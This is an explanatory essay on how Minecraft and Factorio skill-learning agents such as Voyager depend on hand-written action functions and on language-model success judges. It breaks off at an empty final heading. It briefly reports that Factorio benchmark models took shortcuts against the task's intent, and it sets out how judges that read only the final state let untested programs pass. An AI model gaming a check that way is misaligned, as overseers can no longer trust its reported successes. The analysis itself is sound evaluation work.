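# How far skill-learning game agents depend on ready-made actions and exact success checks

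## What is a skill library, and what must the environment supply for it to grow?

A skill library is a collection of small programs that a software agent has written, tested and saved for later use. These agents use a large language model, a system trained on text that can write both prose and computer code. A surrounding program sends the model a description of the current situation, runs the code it returns, and includes the outcome in the next message. The model itself does not change during this process. Everything the agent learns is stored in the library, so an agent that never gets a program to work, or cannot determine which of its programs worked, learns nothing.

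The best-known case is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues described in *VOYAGER* (2023). It plays Minecraft, a video game in which the player digs up cubic blocks and combines them into tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond. The game sets no goal, which suits an agent that chooses its own. Because each tool depends on earlier ones, a program that fetches wood stays useful later in the game.

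Researchers use the word "skill" loosely. In Voyager, a skill is a program that the agent stored after using it to complete a task. In *Steve-Evolving* (2026), which also concerns a Minecraft agent, a skill is a written summary of what worked, the conditions it needs, and how to verify the result. Both count as skills because the agent gained them by doing something. The "comprehensive skill library" in *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025) instead consists of functions for mining, crafting and fighting that the researchers wrote, supported by thousands of dependencies between items that they had catalogued. A function that researchers provide before the agent learns anything is a primitive, and counting it as a skill credits the agent with learning something it was given.

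### The learning loop

Wang and colleagues publish Voyager's loop as pseudocode, an outline of a program for human readers. Condensed, it runs like this:

```
repeat:
    task = propose(state, tasks completed, tasks failed)
    for up to 4 rounds:
        skills = look_up(task, feedback)
        program = write(task, last program, feedback, errors, critique, skills)
        state, feedback, errors = run(program)
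        success, critique = judge(task, state)
        if success: leave the rounds
    if success: store the program; list the task as completed
    otherwise: list the task as failed
```

In Voyager, GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that also wrote the code, judged which sequences worked, in a separate call with separate instructions. It judged from an exact listing of the agent's state, taken straight from the game's data, with every item in the inventory counted. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2023) correctly label this step "Critic (GPT-4)", but it is often misdescribed. MineDojo, which hosts the project's web page, reprints a line from Forbes about software that "stores sequences that work and remembers what does not", and a reader will naturally suppose that the game, or a program watching it, decided which sequences worked.

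Suppose a game has just begun and the bot, the player's character under software control, carries nothing. GPT-4 receives a standing instruction to seek out new things, the bot's state, and lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposes an easy task, "Mine 3 wood logs". To find skills that might help, the software turns a rough plan for the task into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for the five skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the plan. There are no skills yet, so GPT-4 writes a program from scratch using the functions listed in its prompt.

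Suppose this first program sends the bot north, where it finds no tree within a minute and stops. The judging call receives an empty inventory, returns a failure, and adds a suggestion, perhaps to try another direction. The prompt for the second round includes that suggestion, the old program, the game's messages and any error from the code interpreter. This time the bot collects two oak logs and two spruce logs, one more than the three required. The judge's instructions count an excess as success, so the software stores the program. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes the short description used to find it later.

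From then on, other programs can call it. For example, Wang and colleagues print a skill called craftWoodenPlanks, which turns logs into planks and calls another function, mineWoodLog, when the bot has no logs. Since mineWoodLog is not on the list of supplied functions, it must be an earlier skill. If all four rounds had failed, the software would have listed the task as failed, and GPT-4 would have proposed a different one and could have come back to logs later.

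### What the environment supplies

The loop in the outline is not specific to Minecraft, but it works only where the environment supplies four things: actions that code can trigger, a way to observe the results, a way to judge success, and easy recovery from failure. Minecraft and its software gave Voyager three of these directly. They supplied the judgment of success only indirectly, by making the game state so easy to read that a language model could usually tell whether a task had succeeded.

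An action interface is the set of commands through which an agent can change its world. These commands can be as low-level as key presses or as high-level as a single call that fetches three logs. Voyager's interface is built on Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that controls a Minecraft bot through function calls. According to *LoopNav* (2025), a benchmark for models that predict how a scene will look, Mineflayer loads the blocks around the bot, simulates physics to compute where each movement leads, and sends the new position to the game's server. This involves no key presses or screen images. On top of Mineflayer, Wang and colleagues wrote primitives such as mineBlock, which finds, reaches, digs and picks up blocks in one call. Mineflayer's own calls without those primitives are the bare API (an API is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to another). Even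 the bare API includes route-finding, so it is much higher-level than key presses.

Without a convenient interface, the learning loop stalls at the first task. To get a log using key presses, a program has to turn the view toward a trunk, walk up to it, hold the attack button until the block breaks, and step over the dropped item. If any step fails, the inventory stays empty. After four failed rounds, nothing has been stored, so the agent starts the next task with no more than it had before. Similar problems occur even with interfaces much higher-level than key presses. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Voyager on the bare API as a comparison for their own Minecraft agents. Its fixed first task could fail repeatedly, so they let the agent move on after five failures in a row.

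**Perception.** The loop needs information about the world when the program looks for a tree and when the judge checks for logs. Voyager got this information from a state readout, an exact symbolic report that included item names with counts, the kinds of block within 32 blocks, health and hunger on scales of 20, and position as coordinates. According to its documentation, Mineflayer can find any block in milliseconds. Some of what such software exposes is privileged information, meaning a player at the screen could not see it. For example, Yuan and colleagues point out that mineBlock's search includes blocks behind solid rock. They removed mineBlock from their system and gave their agents a view that stops at the first solid block, but findBlocks, the function mineBlock used for searching, is still on the list of functions their agents may use.

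An agent without a readout has to work from images. It may still act, but its failures become hard to interpret, because the program may have been wrong or the agent may have mistaken a brown wall for a tree. If the critique wrongly blames the program, the agent will try to repair correct code in the next round.

The environment can also make failed attempts easy to recover from. Under Minecraft's ordinary rules, a player who dies drops everything. Voyager's bot revives near the closest ground with its inventory intact. The OpenKAGE agents also keep their inventories, and the game pauses while the model generates a reply, so monsters can't attack in the meantime. Over 30 game days, the OpenKAGE agents died an average of 16 times each, while agents running the rebuilt Voyager on the same language model died an average of 229 times each. If the bot had dropped its tools at each death, a second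 round would often have started in a worse position than the first, and a correct program might have failed because the bot had no pickaxe. Neither study measured how much keeping the inventory helped, because the agents kept it in every run. Where a failed attempt breaks a glass or sends an email, four rounds per task may be unacceptable.

Without a **verdict** on each attempt, the loop has no rule for when to stop retrying or what to store. When Wang and colleagues removed the judge, the agent used all its allowed rounds on every task and found 73% fewer different items.

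### Coded checks and model judges

A success check is any procedure that decides whether the agent completed its task. A coded check uses a program, such as the one that rejects passwords shorter than twelve characters on a web form. A model judge is a language model, or a vision-language model, which also takes images. Someone uses a model judge when they show a chatbot a photograph of a kitchen and ask whether it is clean.

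Either a coded check or a model judge could confirm that the bot has collected three logs. A coded check would add up the logs in the readout and compare the total with three, giving the same answer every time, but somebody has to write it and list what counts as a log (craftWoodenPlanks names seven kinds). A model judge that reads the same numbers needs no such list. Exact state data prevents errors of perception, but the judge can still misinterpret accurate numbers. Wang and colleagues report that theirs sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the bot had beaten a spider.

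In *Auto MC Reward* (Li, Wang and Dai, 2024), a language model writes a Python function that scores a Minecraft agent's behaviour, and a critic component checks the function for errors. Used as a success check, such a function would count as coded, because a program would determine whether the agent had succeeded. However, any mistakes the language model made when writing the function would be repeated on every attempt.

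Both kinds of check can make two errors. A false rejection marks a successful attempt as a failure, as happened with the spider string. A false acceptance marks a failed attempt as a success. This could happen if the bot already carries three logs when the task begins and the new program gathers none. Voyager's judge receives the inventory after the run but not the one before it, so it would wrongly pass the attempt.

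A false acceptance does more damage than a false rejection. It puts a broken program into the library, where later lookups will return it and later programs will call it. The software also lists the task as completed, so the next proposals build on an ability the agent lacks. Voyager's published loop has no step that removes a skill. A false rejection wastes rounds and may throw away a good program, but the task can come up again.

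The easiest coded check to write accepts any program that finishes without an error message. It is a poor check, because a program that searches for trees and finds none would still pass. Wang and colleagues applied this rule to AutoGPT, one of the agents they compared with Voyager. Yuan and colleagues use the same signal to maintain stored skills. For each skill, they count the calls that finished and the calls that raised an error, and the agent that wrote the skill uses these counts to repair or retire it. They note that finishing doesn't show that a call achieved what the caller intended, so their reported 94% success rate for calls to other agents' skills doesn't measure how often those skills did their job. Entry to their library depends on a language model's reading of the day's events, with no independent test afterward.

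### Why self-proposed tasks are hard to check

Researchers who build a benchmark choose its tasks in advance, so they can write a success test for each one. A self-proposed task, one that the agent sets itself, has no ready-made test because it does not exist until the model produces it. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for using a model as the judge instead of "manually coding success checkers for each new task".

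One way around the problem is to have a language model write the test as well. But if the same model writes both the program and the test, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and a wrong program can then pass. Another way is to restrict which tasks the agent may propose, which Voyager also did. It chose its own tasks, but its designers limited the range to suit the judge. Its instructions rule out tasks that the state readout cannot verify, such as placing four torches, and exclude all placing, building, planting and trading. They also ask for set phrases like "Mine [quantity] [block]", so a few general tests could probably have covered many of the remaining tasks.

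Trimming works when a useful supply of checkable tasks remains. In ordinary software work, evidence of success is sparse even after the fact. OpenHands (2026), a company whose agents write code, examined records of real use and could check whether the code survived in the project for only about 4% of the stretches of agent work, and whether the project merged the proposed change for about 6%. It then trained a model to predict success from the record of what the agent did.

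## What did Mineflayer and the hand-written functions do for Voyager?

Mineflayer and the hand-written functions handled almost all of the bot's physical actions. Mineflayer moved the bot, and the functions built on it turned whole jobs, such as smelting iron or killing a pig, into single calls. GPT-4 had to work out which jobs to do, in what order, and what the bot needed to be carrying first. That was hard enough that two of the three agents in the original comparison never made a tool. But Wang and colleagues did not run Voyager without the hand-written functions, so their results can't show how much of its score came from those functions.

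### Primitives and Mineflayer calls

GPT-4's prompt offered both kinds of function. Wang and colleagues label eight of them "implemented by us", and these are the primitives:

| Primitive | What one call does | Mineflayer call the prompt rules out |
|---|---|---|
| exploreUntil | Moves in one direction for up to 60 seconds by default, testing a stopping condition every second | none |
| mineBlock | Finds, reaches, digs and picks up a given number of blocks | bot.dig |
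| craftItem | Finds a crafting table, walks to it, looks up the recipe and crafts the item | bot.craft |
| placeItem | Finds a solid neighbour to attach the block to, walks there, takes the item in hand and places it | bot.placeBlock |
| smeltItem | Walks to a furnace, adds fuel and ore, waits 12 seconds for each item and takes out the result | bot.openFurnace |
| killMob | Finds the nearest creature of a given kind, fights it and walks to where it stood | bot.attack |
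| getItemFromChest | Walks to a chest at any distance, opens it and takes items out | none |
| depositItemIntoChest | Walks to a chest at any distance, opens it and puts items in | none |

Each of Mineflayer's own calls does less than a hand-written function. One walks the bot to a goal, which can be a position, the side of a particular block or a moving animal. Others make the bot hold an item, eat it, look at a point, open a door or sleep until sunrise. The fishing call stops automatically when the bot catches a fish.

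A request for three blocks of iron ore shows how much a single primitive can hold. Condensed, mineBlock runs like this:

```
mineBlock(name, count):
    positions = up to `count` blocks of type `name` within 32 blocks
    targets   = the block stored at each of those positions
    collect(targets), carrying on if there is no path to one of them
```

The first line searches for blocks within range, even through solid rock. The second line turns their positions into a list of blocks to fetch, whose length is the number requested or the number found, whichever is smaller. If there are none, the version printed in the prompt finishes without doing anything. The third line passes the list to collect, and that one call handles the path to each block, the digging and the pickup.

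A human player has to do all of this with a keyboard and mouse. Iron ore is usually underground, so the player has to find a cave or dig a tunnel, then spot the speckled ore in the surrounding stone, often in poor light. After breaking one block and collecting the piece, the player has to find two more. A program working from screen images would need to recognise ore, judge distances and keep its aim steady, but Voyager's programs contain no code for any of these tasks.

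The primitives also served as worked examples. GPT-4's prompt included the code of most of them, so it could copy their pattern when no primitive covered a task. Voyager's skill for filling a bucket follows that pattern. It finds water, walks up to it, looks at it and uses the bucket. Apart from exploreUntil, every action in that skill is one of Mineflayer's own calls.

### Instructions, messages and saved equipment

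Voyager prompted GPT-4 to reuse the supplied programs as much as possible and not to use the five Mineflayer calls in the table's last column. This kept GPT-4 from wasting rounds on its own versions of digging and crafting, but it also left little chance that the library would gain a better way to dig. Voyager also prompted GPT-4 to explore before mining and to choose directions at random, and one example included a comment that iron ore is usually underground.

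When a primitive failed, it often returned a message giving the reason. Wang and colleagues give the example "I cannot make an iron chestplate because I need: 7 more iron ingots", which also contains most of the recipe. The next prompt included these messages, so GPT-4 did not have to infer from an unchanged inventory that the bot was short of iron. The code printed in the prompt produces no such messages, so the functions that actually ran must have been longer than the ones shown to GPT-4. Wang and colleagues also added checks and error handling to keep programs running. When they left the messages out of the prompt, the agent found fewer items, though removing the judge reduced the number by more.

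Equipment was also hard to lose. The bot kept its inventory when it died, and it took back its crafting table and furnace after each program. If it hadn't taken them back, a bot that crafted a pickaxe and walked over the next hill would have left its table behind, and craftItem looks for a table only within 32 blocks. The agent would have needed to go back or build another table, which isn't difficult but gives a program one more thing to get wrong.

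### What GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft

Voyager also needed knowledge of Minecraft that a list of functions doesn't show, such as that a furnace turns raw iron into ingots and that mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had learned much of this in training. Once the bot had completed 15 tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote and answered questions about the bot's situation before each new one. It could use a Minecraft wiki for the answers, but Wang and colleagues call the wiki optional because GPT-3.5 already understood the game well. They expected a reference work to matter more in a domain the model hadn't been trained on.

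GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft had gaps. It sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. But GPT-4 could still put tasks in a workable order. When Wang and colleagues replaced its proposals with random picks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the number of different items the agent found fell by 93%. Random picks ignore the bot's current situation as well as the rules of the game, so missing knowledge can't account for the whole drop. The test does show that the agent achieves little with the primitives when it tries things in the wrong order.

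Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, offer a way to separate this knowledge from the rest of an agent's ability. They study how agents discover tools, and they write the probability of success as

S = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the agent comes across what it needs, R the chance that it then recognises what to do with it, and E the chance that it carries the plan through. G covers successes by some other route. Their Voyager example is rotten flesh, which zombies drop. C is the chance of seeing a zombie, R the chance of knowing what zombies drop, and E the chance of killing one. If an agent meets a zombie in half its attempts and kills it nine times out of ten, full knowledge gives a success rate of 45%. An agent with only a one-in-ten chance of making the connection would manage 4.5%, with exactly the same fighting ability. (These figures are an illustration, with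 G set to zero.)

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues argue that R, understanding the zombie's value, is trivial for GPT-4 because it already knows what zombies drop. In this example, Voyager also had help with the other two factors. Its state readout named creatures within 32 blocks, which helped it notice the zombie, and killMob did the fighting in one call.

To see how models do without prior knowledge, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues built a puzzle game with random letters in place of object names. The agent must open a set of locked doors. It can collect keys slowly or find out which two parts combine into a machine that makes them. Each model played 180 episodes. Larger models generally won more often, but they were often less likely to build the machine once they held the parts. Claude Opus built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku. The games did not involve Voyager or Minecraft,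 so they don't show how Voyager would have done with unfamiliar rules. But they are a reason not to assume that it would have discovered for itself what it knew from training.

### The scores

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods that were not designed for Minecraft. ReAct has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, Reflexion adds written reflection on what went wrong, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. The researchers ran each agent three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations per run. In each iteration, the agent requests one program from the model and runs it.

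Voyager obtained 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs, an average of 63. AutoGPT obtained 11, 22 and 25, and the headline figure of 3.3 times as many items comes from this comparison. Reflexion found five items in every run and ReAct found between two and four, mostly things like dirt, sand and logs. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents.

The paper reports how many iterations each agent needed to reach each tool level. The figures in brackets show how many of three runs succeeded.

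| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Reflexion | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

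The paper reports that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, stone tools 8.5 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. These figures are AutoGPT's averages divided by Voyager's.

AutoGPT's numbers need some care, though, because the list of items from its first run contains no tools, yet according to the table, it made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs. And if the figure after the ± sign is a standard deviation, the iron result is impossible within the stated limit of 160 iterations, because three numbers between 0 and 160 that average 135 can't have a standard deviation of 103. One slow run that continued past 160 iterations before making its tools would explain both problems, but the paper doesn't describe such a run. Voyager was clearly quicker, but how many times quicker is much less certain, since one slow run could account for a large part of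 an average of three.

A second experiment tested whether skills from one world were useful in another. Wang and colleagues emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world and set four tasks that were new to the agents, with a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 broke each task into smaller goals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
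| ReAct | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Reflexion | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) |

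### What the learned library added to the primitives

Comparing the two Voyager rows in each table comes closest to separating what the agent learned from what it was given, because both versions had the primitives but only one could store and look up skills.

At the start of a game the library made little difference, as one would expect, since a new library is almost empty. Voyager reached wooden tools one iteration sooner with it and stone tools two iterations later, and both gaps are within the spread between runs. It reached iron tools in 21 iterations with the library and 29 without it, but with three runs each and spreads of 7 and 11, that gap could still be chance. The diamond result, one success in three runs with the library and none in three without it, could also be chance, because an agent that succeeds in a third of its runs on average would fail three times in a row about 30%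 of the time.

The new-world test gives better evidence because the library was full from the beginning. With it, Voyager needed 17 fewer iterations for the diamond pickaxe, 12 fewer for the golden sword, 6 fewer for the lava bucket and 8 fewer for the compass. The compass gap is well beyond the spread between attempts. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, compared with 12 of 12 with it, so the main benefit was speed. Given the primitives, GPT-4 could nearly always write what it needed from scratch within 50 iterations.

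AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. This is probably the best evidence that the stored programs were useful beyond the primitives, since they helped an agent that had not written them. When neither agent had a library, AutoGPT still did much worse than Voyager. Both used GPT-4 to divide the task into smaller goals, and the main remaining difference that Wang and colleagues list is the judge. On these tasks, checking each step seems to have helped more than reusing past programs.

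The printed skills give some idea of what the agent learned. One mines ten blocks of a deep underground stone by putting an iron pickaxe in the bot's hand, exploring until it finds the stone, and calling mineBlock. Another smelts iron by making sure there is a furnace, finding a free spot for it, and calling placeItem and smeltItem. GPT-4 contributed the order of steps and the checks on what the bot already had. These are worth storing, because a misplaced furnace or a missing pickaxe will stop the job, but they are a much smaller achievement than learning to mine or smelt.

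Some stored skills were unreliable. craftWoodenPlanks searches the inventory for a log and mines one if it finds none. It then still chooses the plank type from the earlier, empty search, so the crafting step fails. A bot that already carried a log when GPT-4 tested the program would not have hit this bug. Voyager had less trouble finding the right skill, which was among the five results in 96.5% of 309 test lookups.

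### The defence that every agent had the same interface

The other agents could probably call the same action functions as Voyager, which would be a reason to doubt that these functions explain its lead. Wang and colleagues don't explicitly say that the agents shared them. They write that they adapted the other methods to run in their setting, and their table of differences between the agents covers seven features, such as error messages and the skill library, but not the action functions.

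If so, the reply works for the ranking. AutoGPT and Voyager both had mineBlock, so something else put Voyager ahead. But the reply doesn't show how high either would score without it. Scores can fall sharply when individual steps become less reliable, even if the planning stays the same. If a task takes ten physical steps in a row and each works 95% of the time, a perfect plan succeeds in about 60% of attempts. If each step works 60% of the time, the same plan succeeds in fewer than 1%.

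Agents may also rank differently under different interfaces. Reliable primitives favor agents that choose good tasks and order steps well, but without them the advantage may go to an agent that is better at repairing low-level code or avoiding danger. When Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Voyager on the bare API, it reached diamond tools less often than an agent with no skill library. They chose that interface because they thought primitives let an agent start at a higher level and so leave it less to learn.

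The comparison is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues write in the summary that Voyager beat the "prior SOTA" (state of the art), but the agents it beat were general methods that they had adapted to Minecraft themselves. They left out existing agents built for the game, such as VPT, which takes only the screen image as input and acts by keyboard and mouse. Their reason was that "we rely on the high-level Mineflayer API to control the agent", which would make the comparison unfair. That reason is sound, but it also means that Voyager's scores don't show progress on the problem VPT was built to solve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that seeing and moving in three dimensions were not their focus.

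### Why a rich interface was not enough

The interface alone does not explain Voyager's results. ReAct and Reflexion apparently had the same functions, but neither made even a wooden pickaxe in three runs. ReAct did not see the error messages from its own code, but Reflexion did, and it also had Voyager's judge. Wang and colleagues blame the goal given to these agents, which was to explore and collect as many items as possible. With nothing to break that goal down into steps like "get a log" and "make a table", the agents wandered about and picked up dirt. AutoGPT, which did divide its goal, reached iron tools without any judge.

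Voyager's performance also depended on the model that wrote its programs. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 and changed nothing else, and found that Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many different items with GPT-4. So even with functions as convenient as mineBlock, Voyager still needed a model that could combine them competently.

Factorio, a game about building automated factories, provides a test of the same point outside Minecraft. Drills dig up ore, belts carry it to furnaces, and mechanical arms load the metal into machines that make parts for other machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) gave language models 23 Python functions for playing the game, ten for observing and thirteen for acting. One returns the nearest patch of a resource, and another finds a route between two machines and lays the whole line of pipe or belt. Mistakes produce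 detailed error messages, and the models can read the exact state of every machine.

In the more controlled of two settings, the models had 24 tasks, each to build a factory that makes a certain product. They started with all the parts they needed and every technology available. A coded check then ran the factory for 60 seconds of game time and compared its output with a target, such as 16 plastic bars. The best of six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 7 tasks and succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts. GPT-4o succeeded in 16.6%, and the weakest model, GPT-4o-Mini, in 5.2%.

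The models struggled mostly with spatial layout. They put machines on top of one another, left no room for belts, or placed the loading arms wrongly. When a factory didn't work, they tended to check each machine separately and miss a fault in the overall layout. In one run, GPT-4o made the same mistake with the same function 78 times in a row, getting the same error message each time. The interface allowed much better play, since Hopkins and colleagues used it to outperform the models in the same amount of game time. They were unsure whether a person could finish the game through the interface.

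Voyager's functions choose the location: mineBlock finds ore and goes to it, and craftItem does the same with a crafting table. In Factorio, the functions will place a machine, but the model has to decide where, which is the hard part of building a factory. Voyager mostly avoided this kind of problem because its instructions excluded building and placing tasks. When Wang and colleagues did have it build a house and a portal, a person had to give visual criticism or divide the work into small steps. How much an interface helps therefore depends on whether its functions cover the part of the task that the model does badly, not on how many functions there are.

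In the other Factorio setting, the models had an open map and were told to build the largest factory they could. They had a problem similar to the one that stopped ReAct and Reflexion. Gemini 2 had built simple automatic factories when assigned to, but on the open map it rarely tried, and in one stretch of 100 steps it made more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently put resources into research, which later gave it faster drills and raised its score by about half.

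Later versions of the benchmark had more tasks and better results. Hopkins and colleagues published a version with 33 bounded tasks at NeurIPS in 2025. Version 0.3.0 of the Factorio Learning Environment tested the strongest models of September 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and some of them succeeded for the first time at tasks in the harder half. Part of this progress came from shortcuts, such as carrying materials by hand and storing them in chests, when the aim was a fully automatic factory. The scores also count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages. Errors were still common. Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest error rate, at 23%, and nearly all of its errors came from wrong assumptions about the game's state, with none from invalid code.

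In the same tests, models in the Factorio Learning Environment could define their own functions and call them again later in the run, which is most of what a skill library requires, but they rarely did. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so regularly, and the others kept to the functions they had started with. Voyager's library grew because the surrounding software stored every program that passed the judge, without GPT-4 having to decide to keep it.

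## How did Voyager decide that a task had succeeded?

GPT-4 decided whether a task had succeeded by reading an exact written report of the bot's condition. It could still draw the wrong conclusion from the report, but Wang and colleagues reduced the chance of such mistakes by steering the agent away from tasks whose results the report wouldn't show.

### What the judge received and returned

Wang and colleagues call the judge a critic and the step self-verification. The critic shared no memory with the call that wrote the program, because every call started afresh with fixed instructions followed by current information. The critic received a report of the bot's position, health, hunger, equipment and inventory, the time of day, the type of landscape, the names of nearby blocks, and the contents of any chests. It also received the task and some general advice from GPT-3.5 on how to do it.

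Wang and colleagues left nearby creatures out of this report because they thought this information wouldn't help judge whether a task was complete. The judge's prompt also omits the program, the game's messages and the bot's condition beforehand. Leaving out the messages was useful because Voyager's programs often end by sending one such as "5 raw iron smelted", which can appear even when the smelting hasn't worked. A judge given those messages might have marked a failed task as complete.

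GPT-4 had to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. The fields were its reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and a critique. Wang and colleagues asked for the reasoning first, a common way to get better answers from language models.

The judge's instructions included seven worked examples, five passes and two failures. In one failure, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the bot has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe. The sample answer marks the task as failed and recommends using the table to make a pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. Because this is the full recipe, the example shows that a critique could supply knowledge of the game as well as report a failure. But the judge's input didn't include the program, so it couldn't identify the faulty line.

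In the other failed example, the bot has to put "useless items" into a chest. The example answer marks the task as failed because 28 of the bot's 36 inventory slots are still full and only 20 should be. The printed task doesn't mention this limit, which presumably came from the extra advice that Wang and colleagues replaced with dots in the example. The limit makes success checkable from the inventory, which shows how many slots are full but not which items are useless.

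### Why most tasks came down to a count

The task "Mine 5 iron ore" describes something the bot does underground, but the judge didn't need to know anything about the digging. Breaking iron ore yields an item called raw iron, which goes into the inventory. In the worked example, the bot has five pieces of raw iron and a stone pickaxe, and it passes. As code, the whole check would be one comparison:

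```
success = inventory["raw_iron"] >= 5
```

The only difficulty is knowing that iron ore turns into raw iron. The example explains this, and GPT-4 already knew many similar facts about other blocks, so nobody had to write them out.

The instructions for proposing tasks suggest six set phrases, which begin with "Mine", "Craft", "Smelt", "Cook", "Equip" and "Kill". Mining, crafting, smelting and cooking leave something in the inventory that the judge can count, and the equipment field shows what the bot is wearing or holding. The report doesn't record dead creatures, so the judge had to infer a kill from what the creature dropped. The only mistake by the judge that Wang and colleagues describe was on a kill task, where it overlooked the spider string.

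GPT-4 judged whether Voyager had completed a task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, incorrectly describes this check as "deterministic execution verification", which would mean that a fixed rule determined success from running the program. Wang and colleagues did set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero for judging. That doesn't prevent mistakes, and GPT-4 would be likely to repeat a mistake if given the same report again.

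The survey *SoK* contrasts Voyager's success with SkillsBench, a benchmark on which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It suggests that automated verification explains the difference. That may well be right, but Voyager's verifier was a language model that had exact data and easily judged tasks, so its success supports that kind of check rather than fixed rules.

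### What the final state leaves out

Three of the worked examples teach the judge to accept indirect evidence. The last column of this table lists possible errors inferred from the prompt; Wang and colleagues don't report any of them.

| Task | What the example accepts as proof | How a failed attempt could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | The bot had rotten flesh already |
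| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks | A village farm lies within 32 blocks |
| Eat 1 item of food | A full hunger bar | The bar was full to begin with |

The zombie error could happen as follows. Suppose the bot goes fishing and catches a piece of rotten flesh, which sometimes happens in Minecraft. A few tasks later, GPT-4 proposes "Kill 1 zombie" and writes a program that searches for one. It is midday and there are no zombies nearby, so the program stops after a minute. The judge receives an inventory that includes one piece of rotten flesh, as in its worked example, and returns true. The software then stores the program as a zombie-fighting skill, though it has never been tested on a zombie, and adds the task to the completed list.

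Voyager got both a fishing rod and rotten flesh in one of its three main runs, but the list of items doesn't show where the flesh came from.

The same rules can also lead GPT-4 to judge a successful task a failure. If a bot with 8 hunger points out of 20 eats a loaf of bread, it ends up with 13. Its hunger bar still isn't full, and GPT-4 can't see that the bot has one loaf fewer than before, so it may well return false. A zombie can also die without dropping anything, which leaves no item as evidence of the kill.

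Giving the judge the earlier inventory would have prevented some of these errors. The software already had that information, since it had just used the bot's state to write the program. The judge would need to compare against the inventory at the start of the task, not the latest round, or a bot that mined two logs in the first round and one in the second would never pass a three-log task. The judge would still be wrong if the bot caught rotten flesh while fishing during the zombie task, because the count would rise by one.

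One of the five skills that Wang and colleagues print may be a case of this problem. The program is supposed to mine ten pieces of cobbled deepslate, a stone from deep underground, and it searches for blocks of that name. But such blocks are rare in nature, because the stone occurs as plain deepslate and becomes cobbled when a player mines it. The program would therefore usually explore for a minute without finding any, call mineBlock, which would also find none, and then report that it had mined ten.

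GPT-4 must have passed the skill, since it is in the library. Most likely, the bot already had ten pieces from earlier digging or picked them up while tunnelling down in search of more. Either would pass a check that only counts pieces. This is an inference from the printed code, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it. Oddly, the instructions for writing programs show the right approach for ordinary stone, with a comment explaining that cobblestone comes from mining blocks called stone.

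The instructions for writing programs also described how GPT-4 would judge them: "the task completeness check is also based on your final inventory". They asked for programs that check for the items they need and gather whatever is missing, which is sensible for code that other programs will reuse. But if the bot already has everything, the test run skips the gathering code, and GPT-4 passes a program whose most important lines have never run.

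Voyager used GPT-4's verdict on a task both to choose the next task and to decide whether to keep the program. The bot's final inventory is better evidence for the first decision than for the second. A bot with ten pieces of cobbled deepslate is ready for any task that needs them, however it got them, but how it got them matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep a program. False acceptances couldn't directly inflate Voyager's main score, though, because that score counts the different items the bot obtained, not the tasks GPT-4 passed.

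Wang and colleagues write that the judge failed "occasionally" but give no count. *OpenSkill* (2026), which concerns agents that write their own skills, gives a count for a different system. A model-built verifier tested the skills and disagreed with the benchmark's own tests in 33 cases, of which 25 were false acceptances and 8 were false rejections. Some of the falsely accepted outputs were largely correct and failed on a few unusual cases, but two were entirely wrong.

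Those proportions may not hold for Voyager, whose tasks were much easier to judge. But they are a reason not to treat the spider string error as typical just because it is the one Wang and colleagues mention. A false rejection like that is easy to notice because the string is in the inventory despite the verdict of failure, whereas a false acceptance looks like any other success until someone reads the program or watches the run.

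### How Wang and colleagues fitted the tasks to the judge

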